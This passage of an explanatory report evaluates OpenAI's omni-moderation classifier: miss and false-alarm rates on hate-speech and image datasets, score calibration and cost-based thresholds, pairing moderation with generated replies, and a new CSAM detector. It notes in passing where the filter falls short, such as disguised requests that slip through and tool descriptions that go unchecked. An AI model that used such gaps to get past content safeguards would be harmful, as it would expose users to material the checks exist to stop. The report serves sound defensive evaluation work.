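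The old model made opposite mistakes on different kinds of text. On a set of social media posts with implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes and insinuation instead of slurs, it missed 53% of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. On HateXplain, a set of short and mostly explicit posts, it missed only 9% of the hateful posts but wrongly flagged 41% of the others. The published figures for ToxiGen, a set of machine-written texts of which half are implicitly hateful, are inconsistent. The audit reports an accuracy of 70%, but a miss rate of 33% and a false-positive rate of 5.6% would give about 81%. If the accuracy and false-positive rate are right, the model missed about 54% of the hateful texts.

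On ToxiGen, the old model's scores separated hateful from harmless text better than its verdicts did. A randomly chosen hateful text had an 87% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that badly placed thresholds caused some of the errors. Such thresholds are also one of the two possible explanations for omni-moderation's results in Tamil.

Two of the researchers read a sample of the errors and sorted them by cause. Among the texts labeled harmless that OpenAI's model had flagged, 15% were neutral sentences that mentioned a group, 10% contained slurs that members of a group had reclaimed, and 6% were counter-speech, in which people argue against hate. The researchers judged another 10% to be hateful and therefore mislabeled. Among the hateful texts that the model had missed, 19% were implicit hate. These percentages are shares of the errors,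 so they don't show how often the model flagged counter-speech or reclaimed slurs overall.

When the researchers swapped one group's name for another's in otherwise identical sentences, the old OpenAI model's scores changed less overall than any competitor's. But words such as "gay" and "muslim" were among those that contributed most to the model flagging harmless texts.

It isn't clear how much of this carried over to omni-moderation. The only direct comparison comes from a vendor, Portkey, which ran both models on 1,000 texts from HateXplain. The models disagreed on 154 texts, 132 of which only the new model flagged. The new model had lower precision and a slightly lower F1. So on the kind of text where the old model already flagged too much, the new one seems to flag more. Portkey didn't check whether the extra flags fell on counter-speech or reclaimed slurs. The 76% detection rate for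 hate speech in BELLS-O doesn't answer the question either, because it combines open and implicit hate and includes no counter-speech. Hartmann and colleagues designed their audit to be repeatable, and because the API is free, repeating it on omni-moderation would mostly take time.

### Images

There seems to be no independent test that compares omni-moderation's image classifications with human labels, and OpenAI hasn't published an accuracy figure for images.

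The closest thing is a set of counts in *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026), a paper mainly about whether altered images escape detection. Before altering anything, the researchers recorded how many images each service flagged:

| Dataset | Images | Flagged by omni-moderation |
|---|---|---|
| LSPD | 1,000 | 91.2% |
| UnsafeBench, three categories | 3,010 | 23.4% |
| Hateful Memes | 11,605 | 11.5% |

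These rates show how often each service flagged content, not how often it was correct, because the researchers used the services' verdicts instead of the datasets' labels. LSPD comes closest to an accuracy test because it is meant for training and testing pornography detectors. Amazon's service flagged 96.2% of the same 1,000 images and Google's flagged 98.5%. If all of them are pornographic, omni-moderation missed 88 and Google's service missed 15.

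The low figure for Hateful Memes is what one would expect, however hateful the memes are, because omni-moderation doesn't assess images for hate.

The model flagged 23.4% of 3,010 images from *UnsafeBench* (2024), a set of about 10,000 photographs and AI-generated images that people labelled by hand. The paper is older than omni-moderation, so its own tests don't include the model. The 3,010 images cover sexual content, violence and self-harm, the three areas in which the model assesses images. Without the labels, 23.4% could mean that the model missed most of the harmful images or that most of the images were harmless. Comparing the model's 3,010 results with the existing labels would give the first independent detection and false-positive rates for images, without new API requests.

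## Calibrated scores and use in real products

Most of the tests so far measured how accurately omni-moderation classifies content as harmful or harmless at a fixed cut-off. In 2024 OpenAI also said that the scores behind those verdicts now reflected more accurately how likely content is to violate the relevant policy, and that they would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". If that is true, a developer can work out a sensible threshold from how serious each kind of mistake would be.

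### What calibration means

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies. If its harassment scores are calibrated, about 80% of messages that score about 0.8 violate the harassment policy, as do about 10% of messages that score about 0.1.

Calibration is different from accuracy. Suppose 5% of a forum's posts are harmful and a program gives every post a score of 0.05. Its scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for separating harmful posts from harmless ones. Another program might score every harmful post 0.3 and every harmless post 0.01. Its scores separate the two groups perfectly but are badly calibrated, because all of the posts scored 0.3 are harmful, while a calibrated score of 0.3 would mean that 30% of them are.

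*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found a similar mismatch in real systems. The study compared 13 AI models as moderators on about 1,400 items from seven public datasets. Among the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the smallest gap between its confidence and how often it was right, yet it missed 54% of the harmful items. Hu also rescaled the confidence of six general-purpose models, using a single number for each. This cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any verdict. Poor calibration can therefore be easy to repair with some labelled examples, but rescaling doesn't help a model that ranks harmless posts above harmful ones.

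### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that a post is harmful, C_miss the cost of leaving a harmful post alone and C_fp the cost of flagging a harmless one. Leaving the post alone costs p × C_miss on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_fp. Flagging is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_miss)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a post is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. Flagging 100 posts that score exactly 0.2 causes 80 false alarms, or 80 units of harm if each false alarm counts as one. Flagging none of them causes 20 misses at 4 units each, which is also 80. For 100 posts that score 0.3, flagging them all causes 70 units of harm and flagging none causes 120.

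The right threshold therefore varies a lot between products, as these invented examples show:

| Product | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chat app for young children | 19 times | 0.05 |
| Public forum | 4 times | 0.2 |
| Product where both mistakes are equally bad | Equal | 0.5 |
| Writing tool for crime novelists | One quarter | 0.8 |

The formula assumes that a correct flag costs nothing, which is reasonable if the software blocks content automatically. If a paid reviewer reads every flagged post, correct flags cost money too. Assuming the reviewer always decides correctly, a review is worthwhile when p × C_miss is more than the cost of the review. If a miss costs 50 times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.02.

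The formula also works backwards, showing how much worse than a false alarm a miss must be to justify a given threshold. In the earlier forum example, the API flagged an image for violence at 0.35. If the scores are calibrated, a threshold that low suits a product where a miss is at least 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm. For graphic violence, the API did not flag OpenAI's war-film frame at 0.377, which implies a ratio below 1.7. Developers who rely on the API's flags accept these ratios, whether or not they suit the product.

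Calibration also depends on the mix of content. Suppose OpenAI calibrated the scores on traffic in which 5% of messages were harmful, while only 0.5% of a forum's messages are. Assume that harmful messages look the same in both places, and so do harmless ones. Among messages that score 0.8 on OpenAI's traffic, four are harmful for every harmless one. Harmful messages are about a tenth as common on the forum, so the ratio there is about 0.4 to 1, and only 28% of messages that score 0.8 are harmful. OpenAI hasn't said what mix it used. The scores also estimate violations of OpenAI's own policies, so a forum with stricter rules would find more violations at every score.

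### The evidence for OpenAI's claim

The most direct evidence of calibration would be a calibration curve, which plots the share of harmful items at each score, but OpenAI hasn't published one for omni-moderation. The AUPRC figures in OpenAI's June 2026 document don't measure calibration, since halving every score would make calibrated scores miscalibrated but leave AUPRC unchanged.

No outside measurement of omni-moderation's calibration has turned up either. Hu tested 13 systems, including four guardrail models and two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, but not omni-moderation. The six general-purpose models in the main study were overconfident, averaging 94% confidence but only 74% accuracy. The guardrail models were better calibrated on average, but that doesn't show how well calibrated omni-moderation is. Hu published the list of test items, so anyone could run them through the free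 API.

The Singapore tests give reason to doubt that the model's scores are calibrated for Tamil. About three quarters of the Tamil texts that scored below 0.5 in every category were labeled harmful in the test. That is more than one would expect from calibrated scores, though the test had an unusually high share of harmful texts and defined harm more broadly than OpenAI does.

One of OpenAI's own examples also has inconsistent scores. *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, OpenAI's 2024 announcement on its developer forum, includes a sample response for the message "I want to kill them!" with a picture of a crowd. The input scores 0.63 for threatening harassment but only 0.30 for harassment. Threatening harassment is by definition a kind of harassment, so it can't be more likely than harassment. At least one of the scores must therefore be wrong as a probability.

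This doesn't disprove OpenAI's claim, because calibration is an average over many items and the sample may only be an illustration. But a developer who checked only the harassment score against a threshold of 0.5 would miss the threat. Using the higher of the two scores would avoid that.

In the forum announcement, OpenAI told developers that thresholds chosen for one model "should work very similarly" with the next. This is still untested because OpenAI hasn't released a successor. Its current guide is more cautious and includes a warning about recalibration, which developers would be wise to heed.

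In a reply to the announcement, a user reported that one input's harassment score rose from 0.46 with the older text-only model to 0.89 with omni-moderation, while its graphic violence score fell from 0.46 to 0.18. After the switch, a product with a harassment threshold of 0.5 would have started flagging the input, and one with a graphic violence threshold of 0.3 would have stopped. This change doesn't break OpenAI's promise, which covered only later models.

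Developers can check the calibration on their own content. To test a threshold of 0.2, a forum's moderators could label 200 posts that scored close to 0.2. If the scores are calibrated, about 40 should be harmful, though the count would usually vary between 29 and 51 by chance. If only 10 are harmful, the threshold is too low for that forum, and the moderators can try higher scores until about one post in five is harmful. They would need to repeat the check for each category and language they rely on, and whenever OpenAI changes the model.

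### Grammarly and ElevenLabs

In its release-day announcement of omni-moderation, OpenAI named two companies that were using the Moderation API. Grammarly, which makes a writing assistant, used it as one of the guardrails for its AI features. ElevenLabs, which makes AI audio products, used it alongside in-house tools to scan generated content and prevent or flag output that violated its policies. Given the timing, the companies' experience was probably with the older model. OpenAI gave no thresholds or error rates for either product.

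OpenAI says Grammarly wanted its output to be "safe and fair". The API can help with only part of that, because none of its thirteen categories covers fairness. A job advert that subtly discourages older applicants would probably not be flagged. A writing assistant also has to handle harmless text about violent subjects, such as a crime novel or a police report, and it would be useless for such work if it blocked everything the API flags for violence.

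Omni-moderation doesn't accept audio, so ElevenLabs can use it to check the words of a recording but not whose voice the recording imitates. A scammer who uses a cloned voice to ask a grandmother for money might use only innocent words. ElevenLabs would need other tools to catch that, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe the ones ElevenLabs has.

### One chat turn with moderation scores

Both companies used the API before OpenAI added the option to get moderation scores together with a generated response. In its guide to the newer option, OpenAI uses the example of an application that asks GPT-6.2 Astra, a text-generating model, to draft a reply to someone who wants instructions for making a weapon. The reply should refuse briefly and suggest a safer alternative. The turn works like this:

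1. The application sends the request and names omni-moderation-latest in the moderation setting.
2. GPT-6.2 Astra writes its answer as usual, even if the request violates a policy.
3. The API returns the answer with one moderation result for the input and another for the output.
4. The application checks that both results are there and that neither is an error.
5. The application decides whether to show the answer.

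In this example, the API might flag both the input and the output, because both discuss making a weapon. An application that hides every flagged answer would then hide a perfectly good refusal. A developer could use rules like these instead:

| Input | Output | Likely explanation | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Not flagged | The model refused or gave a harmless answer | Show the answer and log the request |
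| Flagged | Flagged | The model helped, or its refusal discusses the harm | Hold the answer for a second check |
| Not flagged | Flagged | A disguised request succeeded, or the flag is a false alarm | Hold the answer for a second check |
| Error or no result on either side | | The moderation step failed | Run the check again before showing the answer |

The first rule will let some harmful answers through, since omni-moderation missed about 30% of them in BELLS-O.

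Failed moderation checks are easy to overlook. In August 2026, the JavaScript example in OpenAI's guide checked only for errors, but by November it also checked for missing results. Some applications request several alternative answers and choose one. The Chat Completions API, one of OpenAI's two text-generation services, returns a moderation result for each alternative, but the sample code reads only the first result. A developer who copies the code could show an answer without checking its moderation result.

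The scores also don't cover everything the text model receives. If the model can use tools, such as a search engine or a customer database, omni-moderation checks what the model sends to a tool and what the tool returns, provided that both appear in the conversation. It does not check the tools' names or descriptions.

When an application streams an answer, the moderation scores arrive at the end. The application can hold the text back until then, but users lose the benefit of streaming. It can also show the text immediately and remove it if the API flags it, but the user may already have read it. A compromise is to send each finished paragraph to the standalone moderation service, which requires more requests and bases each verdict on less context.

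Some developers doubted that the new option was useful. In *New feature*, a June 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one objected that it doesn't stop harmful input from reaching the text model. The developer feared that OpenAI could still ban a company for what its users send, and that the option would create false confidence. A reply, apparently from OpenAI staff, confirmed that the scores don't block anything and recommended screening input with the standalone service first. In BELLS-O, the standalone check took about a third of a second.

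Another developer in the thread liked the option for chained tasks, where one model's output becomes the next model's input. The score for the first output then also covers the next input, which saves a separate request. For a public chatbot, it seems safer to check the user's message first and use the newer option for the answer.

### Images of child sexual abuse

OpenAI tells developers never to submit known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and not to send suspected material to omni-moderation-latest, which has no image category for it. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends hash matching, which compares an upload's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and dedicated classifiers for new images. A site that sends every upload to omni-moderation will probably send some abuse images unknowingly, so it makes sense to run these checks first.

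On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released its own dedicated classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), omni-moderation-csam-latest, which is free for approved organisations. According to OpenAI's changelog, it returns one signal for potential CSAM and another for potential AI-generated CSAM, to help organisations decide which images people should review first. Developers have to call it separately, because it doesn't work with the option that returns scores alongside generated text.

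According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), an organisation can get approval only if it has a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that collects such reports. ROOST makes Coop, a free review tool that worked with the classifier from launch.

OpenAI tested the classifier on user-uploaded images and estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100. Precision would rise from 10% to 19%, which matches OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely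 to contain abuse. At fal, an early tester, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM.

OpenAI also published a model card, a document that describes how the classifier was built and how well it works. ROOST calls it the first for any CSAM classifier. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, also praise OpenAI for publishing it, because performance figures help organisations set thresholds and decide when to involve human reviewers. Camille François, one of the paper's five authors, works at ROOST.

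Rodriguez and colleagues also point to a serious weakness reported in the card. The main signal caught 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups, so it missed them 2.5 to 4 times as often. Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement. Other developers don't publish comparable figures, so nobody outside those companies can tell whether their classifiers do better. ROOST adds that OpenAI's classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, and that OpenAI has not yet tested it on video.
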